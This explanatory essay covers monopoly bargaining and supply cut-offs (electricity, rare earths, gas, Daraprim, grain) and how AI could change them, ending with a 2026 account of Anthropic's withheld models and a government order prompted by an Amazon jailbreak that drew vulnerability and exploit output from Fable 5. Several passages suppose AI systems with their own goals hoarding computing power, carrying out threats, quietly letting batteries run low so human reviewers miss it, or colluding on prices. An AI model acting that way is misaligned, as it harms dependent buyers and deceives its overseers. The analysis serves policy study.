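The town does worse as the electricity becomes more vital to it. If the electricity were worth $200 million to the town, an equal split would set the price at $120 million. The town would then do better to leave and pay $90 million, so the supplier has to match that price. With these costs, the price is $90 million whenever the electricity is worth more than $140 million, the same price the supplier could have got with a final offer. A town that goes dark during negotiations can therefore lose everything it had to bargain over, even against a supplier with no special bargaining skill.

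### The power to make a final offer

A bargainer who calls an offer final may not be believed. If the town refuses the supplier's demand for $88 million, the supplier would rather sell at $70 million than earn nothing. In their survey of bargaining models, Binmore and his co-authors follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often commit themselves. An opponent can dismiss an ultimatum as "mere bombast" unless the person making it would gain by carrying it out.

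A supplier therefore needs a way to make backing down worse than losing the sale. A supplier that serves fifty towns might already have one, because a concession to one town would encourage the other forty-nine to demand the same. A supplier could also sell the town's share of its capacity to someone else as soon as the town refuses, or send a negotiator who has no authority to change the price.

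Small details of procedure can greatly affect how the gains are divided. In face-to-face bargaining, a party that wants to leave has to hear the other side's offer first, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes Avner Shaked's work on "high tech" markets, by which he meant deals made quickly over the telephone, where a trader can make an offer and hang up if the answer is no. Shaked found that the model then has several equilibria, and that the other side believes the ultimatum in only some of them.

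An AI might be better than a person at convincing the other side that it won't back down. A town can't inspect a human negotiator's resolve, but a supplier could publish the software that sets its prices and give up the ability to change it before the contract expires. One AI negotiating with every town could also apply the same policy everywhere, so each town would know that any concession it won would have to be offered to all the others. But if the owner can override the system, the town will go straight to the owner, and the ultimatum will hold only if the owner refuses to give in.

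The town's council could also commit the town by passing a law, slow to repeal, against paying more than $60 million. But if the supplier has already committed to $80 million, that law only guarantees a blackout. The advantage goes to whichever side commits first and makes sure the other knows it, which is another reason to worry about a fast opponent.

### What people do with unfair offers

People often reject offers that game theory predicts they will accept. In an ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Game theory predicts that the proposer will offer the smallest possible amount and that the responder will take it, but *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, a paper on bargaining experiments, notes that laboratory results differ.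 Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

By that standard, a supplier asking for $85 million would be taking a serious risk, because that price would leave the town only a tenth of the gains. Asking for $80 million, which leaves a fifth, might earn the supplier more on average. An AI that was good at predicting the council's reaction would look for the highest price the council was likely to accept.

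Laboratory stakes are usually small, however. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums of up to about 1,600 hours' pay, and designed it to produce many low offers. As the stakes rose, rejections of such offers fell almost to zero. Villagers who refused lost only a windfall, whereas a town that refuses its electricity supplier's terms loses something it already depends on, so rejection would probably be rarer still.

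Whether voters would support refusing an offer depends on the town's fallback. While emergency supply is available at $90 million, turning down $85 million costs the town only $5 million a year, and many voters might think that a fair price for not giving in. Very few would think refusal worthwhile if it left the hospital without power. The town also has a practical reason to refuse. Unlike a player in a one-off game, it will bargain with the same supplier again, so holding out for a month could bring a better price for years. But the people who would suffer most during that month may not be the ones who decide.

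### Rare earths and chips

In 2025 the United States and China each withheld goods that the other could not quickly replace. The situation resembled a bilateral monopoly, although several goods were at stake and other countries produced some of each.

The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022 (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). China's strength was in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. According to *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (International Energy Agency, 2025), China refined most of these metals and made 94 percent of the permanent magnets used in cars, wind turbines and weapons.

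On 4 April 2025 China introduced export controls on seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to get magnets. Some cut production or temporarily shut factories. Rare earth prices in Europe rose to as much as six times those in China.

The United States and China agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but Washington thought Beijing was approving rare earth exports too slowly. In response, it cut off sales of chip design software in late May. China's chip designers depend heavily on this software, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). The ban lasted until 2 July. The broadcaster KVIA reported that, under a deal that followed talks in London, the United States lifted its curbs on the software, jet engines and the chemical ethane, while China agreed to approve rare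 earth exports. Analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS worried in *London Calling* that both sides were learning to keep every source of leverage they had.

Within months both countries had tightened their controls. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. On 9 October China restricted five more rare earths and claimed control over foreign-made products in which Chinese material made up more than 0.1 percent of the value. It also limited exports of the equipment that other countries would need to build their own refineries, which weakens the buyer's fallback if China refuses to sell.

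Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and suspended most of this. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China paused the October controls for a year and promised to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025. The United States paused its ownership rule for a year and cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points. The deal returned the two countries to roughly where they had been before September, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit*.

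Nash's threat model predicts roughly this outcome if the new threats were about equally damaging, because they would cancel out and leave the terms unchanged. But nobody knows how damaging each side thought the threats were, and many commentators saw the tariff cut as a victory for China. Gros (2025), in *Why China also Depends on Western Economies for Rare Earths*, disagreed, arguing that processing capacity gives real leverage only to a country that also has the raw material.

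Most of the older controls stayed in place, including American limits on advanced chips. The White House described China's promised general licences as the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. But exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

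As of early December 2026, the truce depends on short extensions. China has extended its pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, and the United States has done the same for its ownership rule. China has also suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip rules, but did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

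Waiting hurts both sides, though the harm changes over time. In 2026 the IEA found that some heavy rare earths still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. But the leading supplier's share of refining fell from more than 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, according to IEA figures that the trade publication Enlit reported. New mines take around eight years on average to open, so importers can't end their dependence soon. Each extension gives them a little more time to build alternatives, and gives China more time to develop alternatives to imported chips.

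## What has happened when energy, medicine or food was withheld?

Stockpiles, other sellers and new mines determine how long importers can manage without China's rare earths. Storage, substitutes and the time a rival needed to enter the market also strongly influenced the outcomes of five earlier disputes over electricity, gas, a medicine and grain.

If a buyer has a stock S, needs D each month and can get A each month from elsewhere, it can hold out for roughly S ÷ (D − A) months. A country that uses 100 tonnes a month, can buy 60 from others and has 200 in store will last five months. If a new supplier needs eighteen months to start producing, the stock runs out thirteen months before then, and the country has to use less or accept the old supplier's terms. With electricity, S is close to zero, so the buyer faces that choice almost immediately.

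### California's electricity, 2000–01

After California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998, two of its big utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sold most of their gas-fired power stations. By mid-1999 five companies (AES, Reliant, Mirant, Duke and Dynegy) each owned about 2,900 to 4,100 megawatts of generating capacity. The utilities now had to buy power through a new exchange, but regulators had frozen the prices they could charge most customers. None of the five companies dominated the market, and the sellers were only seeking profit.

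California's wholesale electricity bill rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) estimated how much of the increase came from market power, the ability to push prices above the competitive level. They calculated what the price would have been in every hour from June 1998 to October 2000 if each company had run every plant that could cover its running costs.

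To do this, they added up each plant's costs for fuel, maintenance and, around Los Angeles, pollution permits. They ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive and, for each hour, found the last one needed to meet demand. Since plants sometimes break down, they repeated this 100 times for each hour with different random breakdowns, and used the average cost of the last plant as the competitive price. They then multiplied the difference between the actual and competitive prices by the amount of electricity sold, leaving out power that regulators priced separately.

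| June to October | 1999 ($ million) | 2000 ($ million) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the power efficiently | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Profits that sellers would have made under competition | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |

The figures in the middle row rose because higher gas prices raised the costs of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, and those costs set the price that every cheaper plant received. Even in a perfectly competitive market, the summer bill would have more than tripled between 1998 and 2000.

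Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of market power could include some effects of confusion in a new market. But the gap almost vanished between December and April, when there was plenty of spare capacity. We would expect that pattern if sellers were exploiting scarcity, and it makes it unlikely that the calculation left out a large cost.

A company with an eighth of a market's capacity can set the price if its rivals can't meet demand without it. Suppose demand is 30,000 megawatts and total capacity is 33,000. If one company owns 4,000 megawatts of that capacity, its rivals can supply at most 29,000, so buyers need at least 1,000 from it. Its costs are $40 per megawatt-hour, and the exchange pays every seller the price asked by the last seller it needs.

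If the company offers all its power at cost and a more expensive plant sets the price at $60, it earns 4,000 × ($60 − $40) = $80,000 an hour. If it asks for $250 instead, buyers still need 1,000 megawatts from it after its rivals have sold all they can. It earns 1,000 × ($250 − $40) = $210,000 an hour, with three quarters of its capacity idle. Its rivals also receive $250, so they have no reason to complain. In this example, only a price cap stops the company from asking for more. California's cap was $250 in the late summer of all three years.

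High prices would normally make customers use less, but almost nobody in California paid a price that changed by the hour. Nobody could store much electricity from the night before, either. In late summer 2000, total demand was only 6 percent higher than a year earlier, but imports from other states had fallen by almost half. The load on California's own gas plants rose from about 5,700 megawatts to 10,000, so a single company could do this in many more hours.

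The utilities were buying power for much more than they could charge for it. One went bankrupt and another threatened to. In January 2001 the exchange stopped operating, and a state agency took over most of the buying and negotiated directly with generators. Prices fell in mid-2001, after federal regulators limited them across the western states.

### Russia's gas, 2021–23

Germany bought 55 percent of its gas from Russia in 2021. According to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), Russia began restricting gas supplies that summer, months before it invaded Ukraine. Gazprom, Russia's gas monopoly, cut pipeline deliveries to Europe to almost 20 percent below their usual level. It also controlled Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden, and kept it almost empty. The price of gas in Europe rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to a peak of close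 to €150 in December. Few people outside the industry noticed what Gazprom was doing, partly because data on gas flows were hard to get.

Russia made open demands later. On 31 March 2022 President Putin decreed that buyers must pay in roubles, contrary to their contracts, and Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. In June it reduced flows through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of normal. It soon cut them to 20 percent, and at the end of August it stopped them. Meanwhile Russia offered to supply Germany if a second pipeline, Nord Stream 2, was opened. Moll and colleagues see this offer as an attempt to split Germany from its allies.

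Economists had disagreed about what a cut-off would do to Germany. In March 2022 a group that included Moll and Schularick forecast a loss of 1 to 3 percent of output in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy.

German output grew by 1.9 percent in 2022, shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of that year, and hardly changed in the first three quarters of 2023. These figures don't measure the loss directly, because nobody knows how the economy would have done with Russian gas. But a 12 percent loss would imply that Germany would have grown by about 12 percent with that gas, which is absurd. Moll and colleagues aren't neutral, since some of them made the forecast they are judging, but the figures support them on this point.

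The missing Russian gas amounted to 41 percent of Germany's previous consumption between July and March. Extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Industry cut its gas use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent, which left enough to refill gas storage. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20 percent, but the factories that used their products imported them instead. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad.

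The pessimists had assumed, in effect, that nothing could replace gas in production. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if producers must use inputs in fixed proportions. In that case, 20 percent less gas means 20 percent less output. Moll and colleagues point out that an elasticity of only 0.05 reduces the loss to 2.7 percent. If gas accounts for 1 percent of spending and g is the fraction of the usual gas supply that remains, output as a fraction of normal is

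[0.01 × g^(−19) + 0.99]^(−1/19)

where 19 is 1/0.05 − 1. With g at 0.8, this comes to 0.973. Gas is such a small part of total spending that even a slight ability to use something else goes a long way.

However, the protection weakens quickly as the cut deepens. If Germany had lost 41 percent of its gas and found no other sellers, g would have been 0.59 and the same formula would give a loss of about 25 percent. The formula is crude because it treats the whole economy as a single producer, but the result suggests that Germany's adaptable factories would not have been enough without gas from Norway and the United States.

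Storage probably mattered less than the German government believed at the time. Germany kept buying Russian gas from April to August 2022 to fill its gas stores, which were still about 65 percent full at the end of the winter. Moll and colleagues calculate that the stores would have been about 25 percent full at that point if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March.

Russia may have gained more from Germany's fear of a gas cut-off than from the cut-off itself. While the gas was flowing, many observers thought that Germany was holding back on sanctions and on support for Ukraine to protect its supply. Once Russia had stopped the gas, it had little left to threaten Germany with. Underwater explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 in September 2022. Germany went on buying gas elsewhere, and its spending on gas rose from about 1 percent of total national spending to about 4 percent.

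### How AI could change energy disputes

In 2026, AI helps people run power systems, but there are no reports of it running a large grid by itself. In California, AI agents screen requests to take equipment out of service, and people make the decisions. Just Security describes AI as already embedded in power grids, but being embedded in a grid is very different from being able to switch it off.

If an AI ran the system, it would also decide how full the stores were when a dispute began. Gazprom needed only to leave its gas store at Rehden, in Germany, empty. An AI that scheduled a region's batteries could let them run low in the weeks before its contract renewal, and each night's schedule might look reasonable to a human reviewer. The buyer's best protection is a reserve that the supplier doesn't manage. After the oil crisis of 1973, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency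 and agreed to hold emergency oil reserves. Just Security recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which friendly states would guarantee one another access.

AI could also make apparent competitors act as a single supplier. In the California example, there were 3,000 megawatts of spare capacity, so buyers could do without one company that owned 2,000 megawatts, but not two. If both companies let the same AI set their prices, and it aimed to maximise their joint profit, it could demand $250, which neither could do alone. A regulator who looked only at who owned the plants would miss this.

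Solar panels reduce the problem, because a seller can't cut off sunlight. Just Security notes that a panel, once installed, produces power for 25 to 30 years. But this protects the owner only if the panels and the equipment that connects them to the grid work without the seller's software.

AI might let a rival enter the market sooner by helping it design plants and learn an unfamiliar grid, but building a power station would still take years. A rival that only had to replace the software could be ready much sooner, provided the old operator handed over its records.

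### Daraprim, 2015–20

Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weakened immune systems. Its patent had expired long before Turing Pharmaceuticals, a company founded by Martin Shkreli and later renamed Vyera, bought the American rights in August 2015. Turing raised the price from $13.50 a tablet to $750, according to 340B Report, though the FTC gives the old price as $17.50. *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli* (2022), a Food and Drug Law Institute review, reports that discounts lowered the average price to between $228 and $305 in 2016–19. That was still at least 13 times the old list price.

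Turing had no patent on the drug, so it had no legal right to stop other companies from making it. It was the only supplier because sales were so small that no other company made it. A price of $750 would normally have attracted competitors, so Turing had to keep them out.

A company that wants to sell a generic copy has to show the American drug regulator, the FDA, that its tablet delivers the drug to the body just as the original does, and it needs samples of the original to run the tests. Turing sold Daraprim only through distributors that had agreed not to resell it to generic makers. According to the FTC's complaint, several companies tried for more than a year to get enough tablets, and at least one other gave up.

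The company also blocked rivals' access to the drug's active ingredient and to sales data. It signed an exclusive contract with Fukuzyu, the only manufacturer approved to make the ingredient for the American market, and took steps to stop a second manufacturer from supplying the generic companies it was working with. Two large distributors agreed not to release their sales figures for Daraprim, so a company considering a generic version couldn't tell how much it might earn.

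A Senate investigation in 2016 found it far from clear that refusing to sell samples was illegal, according to Shkreli's lawyer in his appeal to the Supreme Court (Huff (2024), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In December 2019, before any court had ruled on the scheme, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which required drug companies to sell samples to generic makers on reasonable commercial terms within 31 days of a request. The first generic version of Daraprim went on sale in March 2020, about four and a half years after the price rise. Any generic maker would have needed some of that time for tests and approval, but the court attributed at least 18 months of the delay to the scheme, according to Midpage's case summary, *Federal Trade Commission v. Vyera Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2022).

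The FTC and New York's attorney general had sued in January 2020, and six other states later joined. In December 2021 Vyera and its parent company settled, agreeing to pay up to $40 million and to sell Daraprim to any potential generic competitor at list price. Shkreli went to trial and lost. In January 2022 the judge called the scheme "particularly heartless and coercive" (quoted in Business Insurance, *US judge bars Martin Shkreli from pharma industry*, 2022). She banned him from the industry for life and ordered him to pay $64.6 million, the company's estimated excess profit. An appeals court upheld both orders in January 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his challenge to the payment that October.

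The judgment was based on what the company had done to keep rivals out. A supplier that charged $750 without blocking competitors would have had a much stronger legal position, although it would probably have lost its monopoly sooner.

### How AI could change access to medicines

AI systems in 2026 help researchers find drug targets and design molecules, but a new medicine still needs human trials, a regulator's approval and a factory. Faster discovery would have done little for patients who needed Daraprim, because chemists had known how to make it for decades. AI might have helped a rival find another way to make its active ingredient, but the rival would still have needed samples of Daraprim.

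An AI could hold up buyers more easily if it had both designed and manufactured a medicine. Chemists can usually work out the structure of a simple drug from a sample. But a complicated biological medicine depends heavily on how its maker grows and purifies it, and a rival with a sample might need years to find a method that works. If the AI alone knew the method, a rule like the CREATES Act would give competitors samples but not the knowledge to copy them. A compulsory licence, which lets others make a drug without the patent owner's consent, could also leave them without that knowledge.

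Such an AI would differ from Turing in another way, because Turing took over a medicine patients already used. An AI that offered a new cure at an extortionate price might leave nobody worse off than before the cure existed. This is the puzzle in the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a medical researcher.

Some medicines are cheap to stockpile. One Daraprim tablet at the new list price cost as much as 43 at the old one, so a hospital that foresaw the increase could have bought a large reserve for very little. Stockpiling wouldn't work for a treatment that an AI made to order for each patient, because there would be nothing to store and the patient would depend on the supplier for every dose.

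### American wheat for India, 1965–67

In the mid-1960s the United States supplied India with surplus wheat under a law called PL 480, which let India pay mostly in rupees. India could buy wheat from other countries, but it had little foreign currency. President Lyndon Johnson stopped approving large shipments well in advance and began to release only enough wheat for a month or two at a time. He wanted India to put more money and effort into its own farming, and he also resented its criticism of the war in Vietnam.

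The short agreements put India under pressure even while wheat was arriving. One signed on 26 July 1965 covered only 60 days, and its last shipments were due to leave by the end of October. That autumn the American embassy, which had received no reply to numerous earlier messages, warned Johnson directly in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House* that there would be a gap in wheat deliveries even if he renewed the agreement that day. Because the ships took weeks to cross the ocean, Johnson could cause a shortage by delaying his signature.

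The monsoon failed the same year. According to a participant's account in The Globalist, an estimate of the shortfall reached Johnson in November and added to his worry that India was neglecting agriculture. The participant urged India's food minister, C. Subramaniam, not to play down the problem at a meeting with the American agriculture secretary in Rome, fearing that the United States would otherwise not send grain fast enough.

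The pattern continued after the first emergency. Late in 1966, Davis wrote in *Decision Is Due*, an Associated Press report, that wheat shipments to India would end the following month and that officials needed a stopgap by 1 January to avoid a break in supply. By 1967, Washington wanted other countries to match the wheat it supplied. Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, explained in a memorandum that year that the test was how much new grain India had obtained from other sources since the last agreement.

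The conditions could also extend to matters unrelated to food. In October 1967, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* gave the president the option of supplying 3 million tons if India also bought 500,000 tons commercially from the United States. Rostow suggested withholding other aid until India had satisfied Washington about a dispute over aircraft.

Turing spent years keeping rivals away from its customers, as an ordinary monopolist would, but Johnson pressed India to grow more grain and to find other donors, both of which would weaken his hold over the country. India did change its farm policy, but it is hard to say how much the pressure contributed, because Subramaniam already wanted many of the same reforms. Better monsoons and new high-yielding varieties of wheat raised harvests sharply from 1968, and India's need for American wheat declined.

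The United States lost some goodwill because of the policy. Chester Bowles, its ambassador in Delhi, said in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1969) that countries receiving American aid were inclined to disagree with America to prove that they were sovereign. The historian Sarkar writes in *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* that relations between the two countries reached a nadir. Her title refers to India living from one grain shipment to the next.

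Sarkar's case also shows how hard it is to use food as leverage. The Johnson administration gave high priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, yet Sarkar argues that it was unwilling to do what was necessary to keep India from deciding to build them. To get the most from its control of wheat, Washington would have had to convince India that it was prepared to let people starve, which was much harder to believe than a threat to delay a signature for a few weeks.

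### The Soviet grain embargo, 1980–81

On 4 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. The Soviet harvest had been disastrous, and Moscow was planning to import about 36 million tons in the year to September, most of it from the United States. Carter let 8 million tons go ahead under an existing agreement and blocked another 17 million. He intended the embargo to reduce the supply of feed for Soviet livestock.

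The Soviet Union still imported nearly 28 million tons of grain, according to the CIA's intelligence assessment *USSR* (1981). Carter's officials had met the other main exporters on 12 January to ask for their help. Argentina refused, and sold about 6 million tons instead of the 3 million the CIA had expected before the embargo. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain, but said they would keep selling at "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant as much as they had sold in any previous year, or more.

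Other sellers undercut the embargo by replacing about half of the missing 17 million tons. In January 1980 American analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union could replace 6 to 9 million tons if exporters cooperated with the embargo and 12 to 15 million if they didn't. The actual figure was within the range they had predicted for cooperation.

Shipping and port capacity also limited Soviet grain imports. Argentina's harbours were too shallow for the largest grain carriers, so the same amount of grain needed about twice as many ships, which crowded Soviet ports. The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union could have imported much more that year even if it had found more grain to buy. The Soviet Union also paid premium prices for the grain it did find.

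The Soviet Union covered much of the remaining loss by drawing down its reserves. This limited the fall in grain available for animals to 2 percent, instead of the roughly 8 percent the embargo would otherwise have caused. Meat production fell by 3 percent in 1980, partly because of the bad harvest. But the grain already used was no longer in reserve when a second poor harvest increased the country's need for imports in 1981. By then the other exporters had had time to arrange larger sales, and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to import as much as its ports could handle, with or without the embargo.

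The embargo also cost the United States money. Its agriculture department spent about $2.2 billion compensating for the lost sales, according to Agri-Pulse. Zeimetz found in *Effects On The Ussr Of The 1980 U.S. Embargo On Agricultural Exports* that the American share of the Soviet market fell immediately. There is weaker evidence that the embargo caused a long decline in American farm exports worldwide, as farmers later claimed. An official study from 1986, cited by farmdoc daily (2018), attributed most of the decline to other causes, above all the rising dollar.

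Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end the embargo and lifted it in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

### How AI could change food supply

Farmers in 2026 use AI to recognise weeds, guide machinery and decide how much fertiliser to apply. Some tractors can work a field without a driver. People still own the land, choose the crops and sell the harvest, so AI has only limited control over food.

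Grain can be stored for years, so food supplies are easier to protect than electricity supplies. AI could unintentionally weaken that protection. If better forecasts let merchants deliver grain just before people need it, merchants will save money by holding smaller stocks. A country that used to hold six months of grain might then hold one month's supply, and would not notice the change until shipments stopped.

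Argentina could defy the United States because it had its own farms and its own reasons to sell. If the same AI ran farms in both countries, a buyer might lose both suppliers at once.

A new grower can usually enter the market within a season, much faster than a power company can build a plant. But a farm that can't plant for three weeks in spring may lose the whole year's crop, so whoever controls the software that runs its machines could do serious damage with a short stoppage. Farmers could limit the damage by keeping some machines that people can drive, and enough people who can drive them.

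An AI might also be more willing to carry out the threat. Johnson had to consider how a famine would look to voters and the rest of the world. The owner of an AI tool would face similar pressures, but an AI with its own goals might disregard them. If buyers knew this, they would have more reason to give in before anyone went hungry.

### The five cases compared

In these five cases, the sellers who wanted money did well until governments stepped in or rivals arrived. The governments that wanted political concessions got less, and Russia and the United States both lost customers after they stopped selling. But this is a small sample of famous disputes. Buyers who give in to a quiet threat leave little record, so withholding, or threatening to withhold, may work more often than these cases suggest.

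| Case | Storage | Substitutes | Time for others to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's electricity | Almost none | Imports from other states, which fell by almost half | Years to build new power stations |
| Russia's gas | Large, but Gazprom had left Germany's biggest store almost empty | Other gas exporters, imported goods and lower consumption | Months, because other exporters were already producing |
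| Daraprim | Easy, but the price rose overnight | No generic version | About four and a half years, partly because the company blocked rivals |
| American wheat for India | Very little | Other donors, or purchases with scarce foreign currency | Several harvests |
| American grain for the Soviet Union | Large, but much smaller after one year | Argentina, Canada, Australia and Europe | Months, with ships and ports as the main limit |

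## What happens when access to computing power or AI models is cut off?

Unlike a country that loses its gas supplier, a company that loses access to an AI model over the internet usually has no reserves to draw on, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier can cut off access at any moment. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shut down its two most powerful models for every customer within hours of receiving a government order. In that case and two others from the same year (a restricted release in April and a rule on chips in November), people, not AI systems, withheld access.

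### From chips to models

Computing power passes through several companies before it reaches a user. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out time on them. AI developers use that time to train models and run them for customers.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Approximate share | If the supplier refuses |
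|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | All machines that print the finest circuits | Factories keep running until their machines need servicing |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Chip design | Nvidia | 80% or more of AI chips sold on the open market | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | A little over 60% between them | Service stops at once |
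| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers | No dominant supplier | Service stops at once, unless the user has a copy |

The shares are rough industry estimates from 2025, and they depend on what one counts. For example, Google designs AI chips mainly for its own data centres, so Nvidia has a smaller share of all AI computing than of chip sales.

The United States can intervene at several of these layers, because Nvidia, the three cloud companies and the leading Western AI developers are all American. In 2025 it briefly cut off China's supply of chip design software. In 2026 it moved on to models and rented chips.

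### AI needs computing power too

An AI that supplied computing power and had its own goals might prefer to keep it, because AI systems run on it. By contrast, an AI that controlled a region's wheat could do little with it except sell it.

Suppose the town buys computing power instead of electricity, with the same $90 million fallback and the same $65 million price from an equal split. If the AI could instead use the computers for work it values at $70 million, it won't sell for less than that, and an equal split gives a price of $80 million. If it values the work at $100 million, no price suits both sides, and the AI keeps the computers. The town could not end this refusal by accepting worse terms, because the AI is not refusing as a bargaining tactic. AI developers already face a similar choice when they divide their chips between serving customers and training the next model.

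Losing computing power also makes it harder to replace what was lost. A developer without chips can't train a substitute for the models it can no longer buy, whereas a country that loses wheat imports can still plant its own. Stockpiling helps only in part, because nobody can save unused hours on a chip, and newer chips soon outperform the ones a country has stored.

AIs also depend on people. People who control chips and data centres can withhold them from an AI, whereas withholding medicine or bread would not affect it.

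### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Two months before the government's order, Anthropic itself had withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from most customers. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company initially considered it too dangerous to release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers did. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access this way, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

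Customers outside the programme faced a refusal to deal but not a holdup, because Anthropic wasn't asking them for better terms. It presumably gave up much revenue by excluding them. Still, an excluded bank had to defend itself without a tool that some of its competitors might have had, and it couldn't easily check whether danger was the real reason for its exclusion. A supplier could also use safety as a pretext for favouring its partners.

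Anthropic's next steps fit the safety explanation fairly well. On 9 June it released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. It gave a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable also gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI. This limit is harder to judge because it might slow a competitor as well as dangerous research.

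Anthropic had already refused to provide a much stronger customer, the Pentagon, with a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, which meant that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products.

### The order of 12 June

Two days after Anthropic's Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon, a major investor in the company, called government officials about it. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

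On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers lost access to Fable by about 10pm, less than five hours after the written order and with almost no warning.

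The Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally stop goods from leaving the country. The law firm Steptoe explains that they also cover "deemed exports", in which giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered allies, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

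Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. The government's letter gave no specifics, but the company understood the concern to be Amazon's jailbreak. It later tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

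Those tests are good evidence that the order did little about the particular abilities Amazon had demonstrated, but they don't settle whether Fable was safe. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos. A small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model could worry a government more than the same gap in a weaker one, since a determined attacker might widen it. Anthropic thought that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

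### The conditions for lifting it

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after being unavailable for about eighteen days.

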